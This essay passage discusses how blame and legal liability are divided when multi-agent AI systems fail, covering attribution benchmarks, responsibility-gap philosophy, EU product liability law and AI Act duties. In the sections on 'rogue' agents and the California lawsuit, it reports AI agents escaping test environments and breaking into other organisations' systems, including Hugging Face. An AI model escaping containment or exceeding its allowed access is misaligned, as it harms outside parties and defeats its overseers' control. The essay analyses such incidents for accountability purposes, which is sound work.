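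A trace from Wang, Wu and colleagues shows why it can be hard to decide which agent to label as the cause of a failure. The user wanted something within a five-minute walk. A coordinating agent noted this requirement at step 14, a browsing agent searched without regard to it at step 16, and the run failed at step 19. Perhaps the coordinator should have passed the requirement on more clearly, or perhaps the browsing agent should have followed it. A label that allows only one agent leaves out one side of this handoff failure. EMFA resolves such cases with fixed rules about, for instance, when to fault the agent that wrote a plan and when to fault the agent that carried it out. These rules make the labels consistent, but they are decisions about responsibility and do not come from a causal test.

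Hindsight also makes failures harder to attribute, so *CoLFA* (2026) instructs its judge to assess each action by the information the agent had at that step. In the water-tank run, approving the figures was a mistake only if the checker could see the source.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats disagreement between annotators as information worth keeping. This seems the better approach for handoffs, because if two experts blame opposite sides of the same handoff, their disagreement suggests that the handoff itself needs repair.

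Researchers can avoid disputes by planting errors, because they then know where each one is. *BLADE* (2026) uses both planted and natural failures, and removes background data that would give away the planted ones. But a planted error is usually in one agent's action, so a dataset of planted errors will contain few cases in which two agents each acted sensibly on different assumptions.

### Runs that do not replay identically

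Both definitions of the failing step depend on what would have happened if something had been different. Most of the labels and methods rely on someone's judgment about that. The experts who labeled Who&When read logs, and EMFA prompts a language model to imagine the repair. The title of *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states the obvious objection that someone should make the change and run the system again.

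Repeating a run exactly is hard because language models usually choose their words partly at random and websites change between runs. Even with the randomness switched off, a server that handles several requests together may round numbers differently and produce a different answer. Du and Chen get exact replays only with a fixed model, fixed versions of the tools, a simulated environment and a dedicated server. For a commercial model on someone else's computers, they instead replay the run repeatedly and make a statistical estimate, as did people investigating the test-environment breaches of 2026.

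Repeated replays give a probability, but the formula requires a yes or no. Suppose a run fails in 6 of 10 replays without a correction and in 2 of 10 with it. If the correction did nothing, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in six. A hundred replays with the correction and a hundred without would settle whether it helps in general, but not whether it would have prevented the original failure, since some uncorrected replays also succeed.

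Replays have so far improved accuracy only a little. On TraceElephant, adding them raised accuracy in identifying the step responsible from 30.3% to 33.3%, and in identifying the component responsible from 65.9% to 66.7%. Chen and colleagues mostly changed one step at a time, which is the method most likely to miss a failure that either of two faults could have caused on its own.

### More than one way to correct a step

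The formula for the decisive error refers to "a correct action" without specifying which one. In the water-tank run, the search agent could have converted 10 feet to 3.05 metres, and the run would have succeeded. It could also have correctly passed on "10 feet", but then the run would have succeeded only if the calculating agent noticed the unit. The same step can therefore be decisive under one correction and not under the other.

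A large enough correction can make almost any step decisive. The planner at step 1 made no obvious mistake, but it could have warned the others that the source uses feet. If the missing warning counts as a mistake, the decisive error moves from step 2 to step 1. Liao and colleagues limit this problem by asking for the smallest repair, though people may disagree about which repair is smallest.

The definition is also open to interpretation about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues say that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". The definition works as intended if this means only that later agents respond to the corrected step. But if it means that those agents also stop making their own mistakes, correcting a trivial slip at the start would appear to fix runs that failed for different reasons. Liao and colleagues let the rest of the run continue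 after the correction, which is closer to what a replay would test.

### What the trace leaves out

A judge can choose only among the steps in the trace. The engineer who never specified a unit, the manager who removed a second reviewer and the supplier who updated a model overnight do not appear as steps, so scores on these datasets don't measure whether a judge can find them. Du and Chen state this restriction for their own method, which can fully clear a party only if all influence between the parties passed through the recorded messages.

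The datasets also contain only failures, each of which has a culprit. In tests based on robot accidents, Du and Chen found that language-model judges always assigned blame, even when no one was at fault. Wang, Wang and colleagues warn that their tool is for diagnosis and should not be used to judge accountability automatically.

The choice of trace can determine which part is found to have caused the failure. In the triage example, the developer's record starts with the tidied text, so the earliest mistake is the model's reading of "PE". The integrator's record starts with the nurse's note, so the earliest mistake is the deletion of the question mark. A record that started with the hospital's instructions to its nurses might show that nobody had told them to write the words out. Applying the same definition of the decisive error correctly to each record would attribute the failure to a different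 organisation each time.

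## Whether anyone is responsible: the argument for responsibility gaps

An investigator can establish every cause of a failure and still not know whether anyone was to blame. More evidence usually helps, but some philosophers argue that learning machines will sometimes cause harm for which nobody is responsible, no matter how much evidence there is. Such a case is called a *responsibility gap*.

### Matthias's argument

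Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the idea. His argument depends on three premises, though he mostly takes the third for granted:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between suitable alternatives.
2. The people who make and use learning machines sometimes cannot predict or control what those machines do.
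3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

The first premise reflects an ordinary view of blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident she could not have avoided. According to Matthias, the manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

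To support the second premise, Matthias imagines a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed. It learns by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how it works. Matthias adds that knowing how well such lifts perform on average would not rule out this particular wait, and that a person cannot always supervise a machine that works faster or has better information. He thinks people will keep using such machines because simpler programs cannot do the same jobs.

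The language model in a typical product does not keep learning in this way. It stays the same until the developer updates it, so the developer can at least test the version that customers will get. But Matthias also points out that engineers can't simply look up what a neural network has learned and have to infer it from the cases they test, which is still largely true.

### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

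In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) also argues for the third premise. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned, and a human who did the same would face trial for a war crime.

Sparrow considers whom to blame when the weapon attacks the wrong targets. The programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen. In any case, the more independently the weapon chooses, the less the programmers control it, and he compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. An officer who fires ordinary artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, but Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame an officer for targets that the weapon really chose for itself. He argues that the machine could be punished only if it could suffer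 in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.

He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but not mature enough to be responsible for what they do. Since he believes a just war requires someone to answer for each death, he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

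The argument applies to future weapons, and Sparrow says existing ones are more like other long-range weapons. The argument also depends on the machine making a real choice. His later paper *Robots and respect* acknowledges that another argument against these weapons similarly works best if the robot itself does the killing and is not just a means people use.

One of his examples applies to much simpler systems. Software marks each aircraft on a fighter pilot's display as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision but has to rely on the label, so having a person approve the attack doesn't settle who is responsible if the label is wrong.

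### Choosing to use an unpredictable machine

Critics of the second premise reply that somebody chose to use the machine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a manager who puts a car on public roads although he knows that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. They think he can be to blame if it kills someone. Schieman, discussing Sparrow's argument, grants that people who release lethal robots are, in an obvious sense, responsible for what the robots do.

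In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) finds human decisions at every layer of a machine-learning system, from its objective and training to its deployment, the user's request and the supervision afterwards. He would assign responsibility by how specific each person's intention was and how far that person could foresee the harm.

Like Sparrow, Hilbert compares the makers of an AI system to parents, but he cites a cyberbullying case in which parents had a continuing duty to supervise their child once they knew about the child's conduct. His comparison fits most commercial language models better than Sparrow's, because the developer usually still runs the model and can withdraw it, much as parents can still supervise a child who lives at home.

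Matthias anticipated part of this objection. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without adequate warnings, but he distinguishes this from responsibility for the executive's wait. He has a point, because choosing a machine does not show that a company did anything wrong if it had good reasons to use the machine, tested it properly and warned people about its limits. Hilbert's layers have the same weakness, because a decision can be both deliberate and blameless.

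Much of this dispute is about what a person must be able to foresee to be responsible. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer could have predicted the specific behaviour. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), the political theorist Dennis Thompson considers it enough that an executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable.

Thompson's standard is the better one for most products. A driver who speeds past a school is to blame for hitting a child even if she could not have known which child would run out. The standard needs limits, because anyone can foresee that something will go wrong with any machine, and that alone can't make its users guilty of everything it does. But under this standard, unpredictability becomes a weaker excuse as people learn how these systems usually fail. By 2026, language models are well known to leave important facts out of summaries, so a company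 can hardly claim to be surprised when one does.

Other philosophers accept that gaps exist but don't think they are a serious problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 paper by Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller argue that society can accept this if the builders made the risk as low as technology allows and treated the people exposed to it fairly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI, and that leaving the question to engineers would let experts set the standard by which others judge them.

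### Roles and organisations

People also sometimes answer for things they neither controlled nor foresaw, which is a problem for the first premise. If a hospital makes a fatal mistake, its director may have to explain it to the family, apologise and make amends simply because she is the director. This is *role responsibility*, which comes with a position and does not require fault. Similarly, strict liability in law can make a party pay without proof of fault.

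Defenders of the gap argument can reply that explaining and repairing are different from deserving blame. Punishing an officer only because he was in command is the injustice that worries Sparrow. And without punishment, the responsibility may not mean much. Thompson complains about officials who "take responsibility" without facing consequences.

Thompson suggests that an organisation could create grounds for blame by appointing particular people to look for defects in its structure and either correct them or recommend changes. If they neglected that job and a disaster followed, they would be to blame for the neglect, however many other people contributed. They would need to be independent of the organisation but also know it well. Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, because much of the useful knowledge comes from friends inside the organisation.

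Another objection is that the argument overlooks organisations. A company can know more than any one employee does, and it can pay compensation and change its procedures. Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can be a moral agent, but Thompson argues that society can fine or condemn it either way. He objects only to stopping at the organisation, because that treats all its members as equally blameworthy or excuses them all.

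Blaming the organisation is harder when the handoff is between companies. The developer, integrator and hospital behind the triage product have no common management, so perhaps none of them knew enough to be at fault.

### The problem of many hands

A responsibility gap is easy to confuse with the *problem of many hands*. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) described how so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. The same problem arises when several companies contribute to the same software.

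A responsibility gap exists when nobody meets the conditions for blame. This differs from the problem of many hands, in which several people partly meet those conditions or the evidence does not show who meets them. Better records may therefore solve a problem of many hands, but in a responsibility gap they can only confirm that nobody meets the conditions.

Thompson thinks people often give up on individual responsibility too early because they accept bad excuses. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excused one person, it would excuse all the others too, and nobody would be responsible. Another is "I had no choice," which usually means an official disliked all the options.

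He concedes that some responsibility may be left over. The damage from an oil spill, for example, can be much greater than what the individuals involved deserve blame for, even taken together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore treat many hands as one of the causes of responsibility gaps, and note that bureaucracies and corporations produced such gaps long before AI.

### An invented example: the disconnected customer

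A power company must not disconnect customers who depend on medical equipment at home. It uses a product in which a language model summarises customers' letters. The product's software adds an unpaid account to a disconnection list unless the summary mentions such equipment, and a clerk approves each entry.

One customer writes that she cannot pay because her oxygen machine runs all night and has doubled her bill. The summary reads "cannot pay, high usage". The clerk approves the disconnection, the machine stops, and the customer ends up in hospital.

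| Person | What they did | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer at the developer | Tested and announced an update that makes summaries shorter | That anyone used the summaries to decide whom to disconnect |
| Engineer at the integrator | Tested the update on 500 letters and found that no summary left out medical equipment | That some customers mention their equipment only in passing |
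| Manager at the power company | Had staff check every summary against its letter for three months and found no omissions | That an update had since made the summaries shorter |
| Clerk | Read the summary and telephoned the customer twice without an answer, as the rules required | That the letter mentioned an oxygen machine |

This is a handoff failure, because the developer's engineer assumed that readers wanted only the main point, while the integrator's engineer relied on the summaries to include any medical equipment. If all four people acted reasonably on what they knew, none meets the conditions for blame, and there is a responsibility gap. The gap arises because no one person had all the information needed to prevent the harm, and it does not depend on a machine that keeps learning or chooses its own goals.

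A few changes would make the case a problem of many hands. Suppose the integrator's engineer noticed that the summaries were getting shorter but left it to the clerk to catch omissions. Suppose also that the manager had reduced the required phone calls from four to two, and that the clerk suspected the summaries were incomplete but never asked to see a letter. Each of them would then be partly to blame. Or suppose that one employee saw the full letter and ignored it. That employee would be to blame, but nobody could identify them because the company had deleted the log.

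Even the original case may not be a true gap, because it assumes that everyone acted reasonably. By Thompson's standard, the manager should have known that language models sometimes leave details out of summaries. Disconnecting a customer with an oxygen machine could kill her, so perhaps he should have had someone read the whole letter first. But if human readers had missed such details more often than the model did, relying on the summaries would be easier to defend, and the gap might remain.

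### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that philosophers have focused too much on blame. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, one for each kind of responsibility that AI can weaken.

| Gap | What is missing | In the power company's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody does, if all four acted reasonably |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their actions and reasons to others | The clerk cannot tell the customer why the summary left out her machine |
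| Public accountability | A public official who can explain a decision to a body such as a parliament | The city owns the company, but the integrator keeps its software secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Nobody thought it was their job to keep checking summaries against letters |

Handoffs most directly produce the gap in active responsibility. When each side leaves a task to the other, neither sees it as its own duty. This gap exists before anything goes wrong, so a company can look for it in advance. Someone may still be to blame afterwards, because failing to recognise an obvious duty may itself be a fault.

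Handoffs also produce gaps in moral accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis because the AI system is too opaque. The clerk would have trouble giving an explanation even if engineers understood the model perfectly, because those engineers work for another company.

A gap in public accountability can arise only where a public body is involved, and that body's handoff to a private supplier can be enough to create the gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite contractors who could not or would not explain mistakes in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

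True gaps in culpability are probably less common, because they require everyone on both sides of the handoff to have acted reasonably. Nobody has counted them, though, and a count would depend on what one considers reasonable.

As part of a remedy, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose a condition called *tracing*. For each relevant action of a system, at least one person must understand what the system can and cannot do, know that she may have to answer for the action, and be able to carry out that role. At the power company, the clerk knows she is answerable for her approvals but doesn't understand the model's limits. The developer's engineer understands the model better but doesn't know about the disconnections. Giving the clerk a new job title would not fix this unless she could also see the letters and stop a disconnection.

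### "Rogue" agents and scapegoats

After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in several incidents in 2026, companies often called the agents "rogue". In TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable argues that the word gives developers and deployers a convenient scapegoat. He says that such agents almost always do what their developers optimised them to do, but in a way the developers failed to anticipate. He would hold developers responsible for a model's basic safety and the businesses that use it responsible for the access they give it.

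Montel's employer sells security products, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. He may also overstate the case, since an agent that does what it was optimised to do can still do something its developers never wanted, and "rogue" is a reasonable word for that. But calling an agent rogue does not settle who is responsible. If a dog escapes because its owner tied the lead badly, the owner is still at fault, even though he did not want it to run off.

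The idea of a responsibility gap can provide a similar excuse, because a company can claim that nobody could have predicted what its system did, but it can also be a reason for caution. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) cites an argument from a 1979 IBM slide that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. Sparrow similarly uses the gap as a reason not to deploy a weapon. A company that says after an accident that its system was unpredictable should have to explain why it did not take more precautions beforehand.

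Insisting on a culprit carries the opposite danger. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that the desire to blame someone can encourage people to look for a scapegoat. An essay from the New England Board of Higher Education (NEBHE) adds that blaming one "bad guy" preserves the belief that rogue or reckless individuals cause bad things, when a group's decisions may be the real problem. Calling an employee reckless can preserve this belief, and so can calling an AI agent rogue.

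The clerk at the power company is the obvious scapegoat because she gave the final approval, which would put her in Elish's moral crumple zone. An essay on AIhub points out that people in this position also prevent failures by quietly correcting the system's mistakes, while the AI gets the credit. If the clerk had caught 40 earlier errors, the product would have looked reliable, and people might have noticed her work only when she missed one.

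Refusing to blame anyone also has drawbacks. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 decided not to assign individual blame, and one of its chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. Thompson argues that leaving out individual responsibility made the commission's analysis less useful to later decision-makers.

His own approach partly protects against scapegoating, because it requires investigators to say what a person knew or should have known and what else they could realistically have done. The clerk's screen showed only the summary, and she had made the phone calls the rules required. The manager had the authority to change those rules.

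## How the law divides liability along a chain of suppliers

A court can order a company to pay for a harm without finding that anyone was to blame. The customer with the oxygen machine could therefore receive compensation even if the two engineers, the manager and the clerk all acted reasonably. Whether she does depends on what she has to prove, whom she can sue, and whether they have the money to pay.

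### Who pays the victim and who bears the loss

Under *fault liability*, the injured person must prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites court decisions from Australia, Britain and Canada to show that the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about. A company therefore can't escape liability just because nobody could have predicted the particular mistake its AI made. But the injured person has to show which precaution the company should have taken, and she may know very little about how it works.

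Under *strict product liability*, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The manufacturer is then liable, however careful it was.

If several companies are liable for the same damage under *joint and several liability*, the injured person can collect the whole sum from any one of them. The company that paid can then claim the others' shares back from them, which lawyers call *recourse*.

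In the earlier example of the medical transcription app, the developer's update dropped the word "not" from a summary, the integrator skipped the test it had promised, and a patient received penicillin, which she must not take. Suppose her loss is 100,000 euros, both companies are liable, and a court would assign 60% of the loss to the developer, which made the defective component, and 40% to the integrator.

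The patient sues only the integrator, because its name is on the app. The integrator pays her 100,000 euros and recovers 60,000 from the developer. If the developer is insolvent, the patient still gets 100,000 euros, but the integrator recovers little or nothing. The table compares this with *several liability*, under which each company owes only its own share. The table assumes that an insolvent company pays nothing.

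| Rule | Developer | Patient receives | Integrator bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | Solvent | €100,000 | €40,000 | €60,000 |
| Joint and several | Insolvent | €100,000 | €100,000 | €0 |
| Several only | Solvent | €100,000 | €40,000 | €60,000 |
| Several only | Insolvent | €40,000 | €40,000 | €0 |

The two rules give the same result when every company can pay, but they differ in who bears the loss when one cannot. Joint and several liability also lets the patient collect before the companies settle their shares.

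### The EU Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, combines strict liability with joint and several liability and extends both to software. It covers products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 added 9 December itself, because the original text covered only products launched after that day and the old directive covered only those launched before it.

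Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. The triage patient could claim, but the bank that missed 300 extra frauds a week could not, because it is a company. The applicant whose loan the faulty checks rejected could not claim either, because she lost only an opportunity to borrow.

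Software counts as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A component can be intangible, and can be a digital service that the product needs in order to work. A language model that runs on its developer's servers should therefore count as a component of the triage product, even though the integrator never receives a copy.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use it and how other products may affect it. This test suits handoff failures because a court can find the whole product defective without identifying a part that failed to meet its specification.

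The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for defective components that it integrated or agreed to, and so is the component's manufacturer. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A distributor becomes liable if it can't name a responsible company, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. Companies also remain liable for defects that arise from updates under their control, so neither the integrator nor the developer could escape liability for such a defect by arguing that the triage product was safe when the hospital bought it.

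A component maker has a defence if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. The developer of the triage model could argue that its model misread "PE" only because the integrator's software had deleted the question mark. If a court agreed, the patient could claim only from the integrator. The integrator could not reduce what it owes her by blaming the nurses' abbreviation, because a third party's contribution does not lower a manufacturer's liability. The company that assembled the product is therefore likely to pay more for handoff failures than any other party.

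The hospital is not a manufacturer, so a claim against it would depend on national law, which usually requires the claimant to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault claims involving AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Evidence and presumptions

Once the patient shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Under such an order, the integrator would have to produce both versions of the nurse's note, which would reveal the missing question mark.

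Under the European Union's rules, a court presumes that a product is defective if the defendant withholds evidence it should disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. The third condition would not help the triage patient, because a rating of 4 looks ordinary. Once she establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

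In complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the patient shows they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence the defendant has. If the patient sues the integrator, she may not be able to get the developer's test results. She could also sue the developer, but she would first have to identify it, and the developer may lie beyond the *accountability horizon* of the hospital that treated her.

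Germany's new act goes further and lets a court also order suppliers and software providers outside the lawsuit to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). But these outsiders can refuse to reveal their business secrets, and if they disclose nothing, the court does not presume a defect. That seems fair to the integrator, which would otherwise pay because its supplier withheld evidence, but it leaves the patient with no remedy for the missing evidence.

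The German rule may also face a challenge, because the Directive generally forbids countries from offering more or less protection than it does. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that, at a hearing in April 2026, the law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted that a national parliament had the power to add disclosure by third parties. The Bundestag added the disclosure rule despite his objection.

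### Countries that are late or differ

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries were behind schedule. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), dated 3 November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished and 13 countries, including France and Spain, as having reported no significant progress. It omits Germany, which published its act on 27 October. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Ireland had not published a draft five days before the deadline, although its government had indicated that it would finish on time.

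A delay matters to victims because they generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has turned it into law. In the meantime they have to rely on the older national rules, which courts should interpret in line with the Directive as far as possible.

The new laws also differ. Eversheds Sutherland report that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the fallback presumption, so a claimant there needs to show only that proof is difficult. The same triage failure could therefore be easier to prove in Sweden than in Germany.

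### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI. It requires them to share information and keep records that a victim might need, but it does not give victims a right to compensation. Most of these duties concern *high-risk* systems, which include those used for emergency triage.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act covers companies that change an AI system or supply parts of it. A company takes on all of a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A hospital that used a general-purpose chatbot for triage would fall under the last rule. The original provider must then give the new provider information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

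Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and access the suppliers will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The rule forces the two sides to discuss their handoff, but like any interface agreement, theirs covers only what they think to write down.

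Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to competent people, monitor the system and tell the provider about serious incidents. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That may be too short for a lawsuit, because the Product Liability Directive gives an injured person three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A deployer may lawfully delete the logs before the person sues, and a court can't order it to hand over logs it no longer has.

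Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes.

That last rule would preserve useful evidence, but only if the provider hears about the incident. In the triage example, a hospital that blames the nurse's short note has no reason to report a problem with the software.

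None of this will help much for a while. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 73 covers the same systems, so it should have little practical effect before those dates. The delay also weakens the Product Liability Directive, because victims cannot use a breach of the postponed duties to establish a presumption of defect until those duties apply.

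### Benavides v. Tesla

American courts often divide liability by percentages. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and set compensation at about $129 million. Joint and several liability would have let the victims seek the driver's share from Tesla as well, but Florida had largely abolished it, so Tesla owed only its own third of the compensation, about $42.6 million. The driver had already settled separately.

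The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. The punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of that total and don't follow from Tesla's 33% share of the fault. In February 2026, the trial judge refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, but an appeal court can still change these amounts.

Like the Uber crash in Tempe, the case involved an inattentive driver and a company that relied on the driver to pay attention. The jury could hold both responsible. But Tesla made both the car and the software, so the verdict offers little guidance on how to divide a company's share among a developer, an integrator and a deployer.

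### California's AB 316 and its case against OpenAI

Companies have sometimes tried to blame the AI itself. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't make the similar argument that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

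AB 316 bars a developer from arguing that "the agent did it", but defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that another company was at fault. For example, a developer may argue that the customer gave the agent too much access.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI (*People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*) over a July attack in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

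California makes two claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It claims that OpenAI broke a law against unfair business practices, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that OpenAI's testing was a *public nuisance*, meaning something that harms or endangers a community. Neither claim requires the state to identify the employee who made the decisive mistake. The complaint also lists 100 unnamed defendants, so the state can add others later.

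California is asking for court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It cites more than 80 occasions on which, by OpenAI's own account, the company lost control of agents during tests. If a court counted each occasion as one violation, the penalties for 80 violations would total $400,000 across the two named defendants. A court might count very differently, but on that count the orders and the surrender of profits would matter far more than the penalties. None of these remedies would directly compensate Hugging Face.

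OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also pointed to its published technical reports and strengthened safeguards. A risk that every laboratory knows about is foreseeable, so this reply may be better evidence that OpenAI was no worse than its competitors than that it was careful enough. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK reported on the case.

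### Contracts that shift the risk

Companies can also divide the risk by contract. An article in the National Law Review warns customers about vendors that advertise AI agents as ready for business use but disclaim meaningful responsibility for what the agents do without authorisation. It advises buyers to negotiate limits on the agent's access, approval steps, audit rights, and terms on incidents and changes to the model.

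This is good advice for a customer with bargaining power, but a small hospital that buys from a large vendor may have to accept the standard terms.

In the EU, a contract can't reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured person, but it can affect the manufacturer's right to recover that money from a supplier. The Product Liability Directive specifically allows a manufacturer to waive this right by contract when the supplier is a small software company. This protects a start-up that supplies a large carmaker, for example. With language models, however, a small integrator often depends on a very large developer. The Directive leaves recovery from a large supplier to national law and does not expressly forbid the supplier to limit it by contract.

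Suppose the transcription app's integrator had accepted terms that capped the developer's liability at 5,000 euros, and that national law upheld the cap. The integrator would pay the patient 100,000 euros, recover 5,000 from the developer and bear the other 95,000, although the court assigned it only 40% of the loss. The developer would bear 5% instead of 60%. The patient would be no worse off unless the integrator went bankrupt, and even then she could claim from the developer directly.

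Large developers are not certain they can avoid such claims. Blycha and colleagues quote Anthropic's filing for its share offering, which warns investors of possible claims over its agents' autonomous actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent". Companies list many unlikely risks in such filings, so the warning shows only that the law is unsettled.

### Should each company pay in proportion to its contribution?

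Reed and colleagues argue that regulators should allocate responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while the regulated user of the AI remains primarily responsible. Their proposal concerns regulatory duties, but the same approach could apply to compensation.

One argument for proportional liability is fairness. Under joint and several liability, a company that was 10% responsible for the harm may have to pay all the damages because it is the only one with money. Proportional liability also gives every company a reason to fix its own part of the system. A developer that expects its customers to pay for its mistakes has less reason to test an update against their uses. A small company can also insure against its own share more easily than against the bankruptcy of everyone else in the chain.

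One objection is that nobody knows how to measure contributions precisely. In the example of the retailer's missing zero, Shapley's method attributed two-thirds of the harm to the pricing model when the log recorded its fault as one step, and five-sixths when the log recorded it as two. On a claim for 100,000 euros, the model's supplier would owe about 66,700 euros in the first case and 83,300 in the second. Each company would have a reason to argue for the log that lowered its share. A judge could estimate the shares roughly, as the jury did in Miami, but would still need evidence that the companies may not have kept.

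Proportional liability is also hard on the victim. She would have to find and sue every company to recover her full loss, and she would lose the share of any that was insolvent or that she could not identify. The companies chose their suppliers and could have checked those suppliers' finances, while the patient probably didn't know that the app contained another company's model.

Dividing liability proportionally makes more sense at the second stage, when the companies settle with one another. The patient gets her money first, and then the companies, which know far more about the product than she does, argue about their shares. The Product Liability Directive works roughly this way, but contracts and missing records can prevent the second stage from working. A company that wants its money back from a supplier has to prove what the supplier's model did, and the Directive's disclosure rules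 and presumptions may not help because they were written for the injured person's claim.

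## How investigations find or miss faults at handoffs

When companies argue over their shares of a loss, they usually rely on an investigation of the accident. Even an honest and careful investigator can miss a fault at a handoff, because they may use a method that examines only one side of the handoff or have no access to the other side.

### Three methods

The simplest method is the *five whys*, which Toyota made popular. The investigator asks why the accident happened, then why that cause arose, and continues for about five steps. It is a quick form of *root-cause analysis*, which traces an accident back to an underlying cause. Many such analyses follow a single chain of causes, though some use a branching diagram called a fault tree. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites work that used language models to suggest causes for fault trees from reports of AI incidents. The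 quality of the reports limits the quality of these trees.

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every defence has holes, and an accident happens when they line up. An investigator who uses this model asks which defences should have stopped the accident and why each one failed. Some of these failures result from decisions that managers made years earlier.

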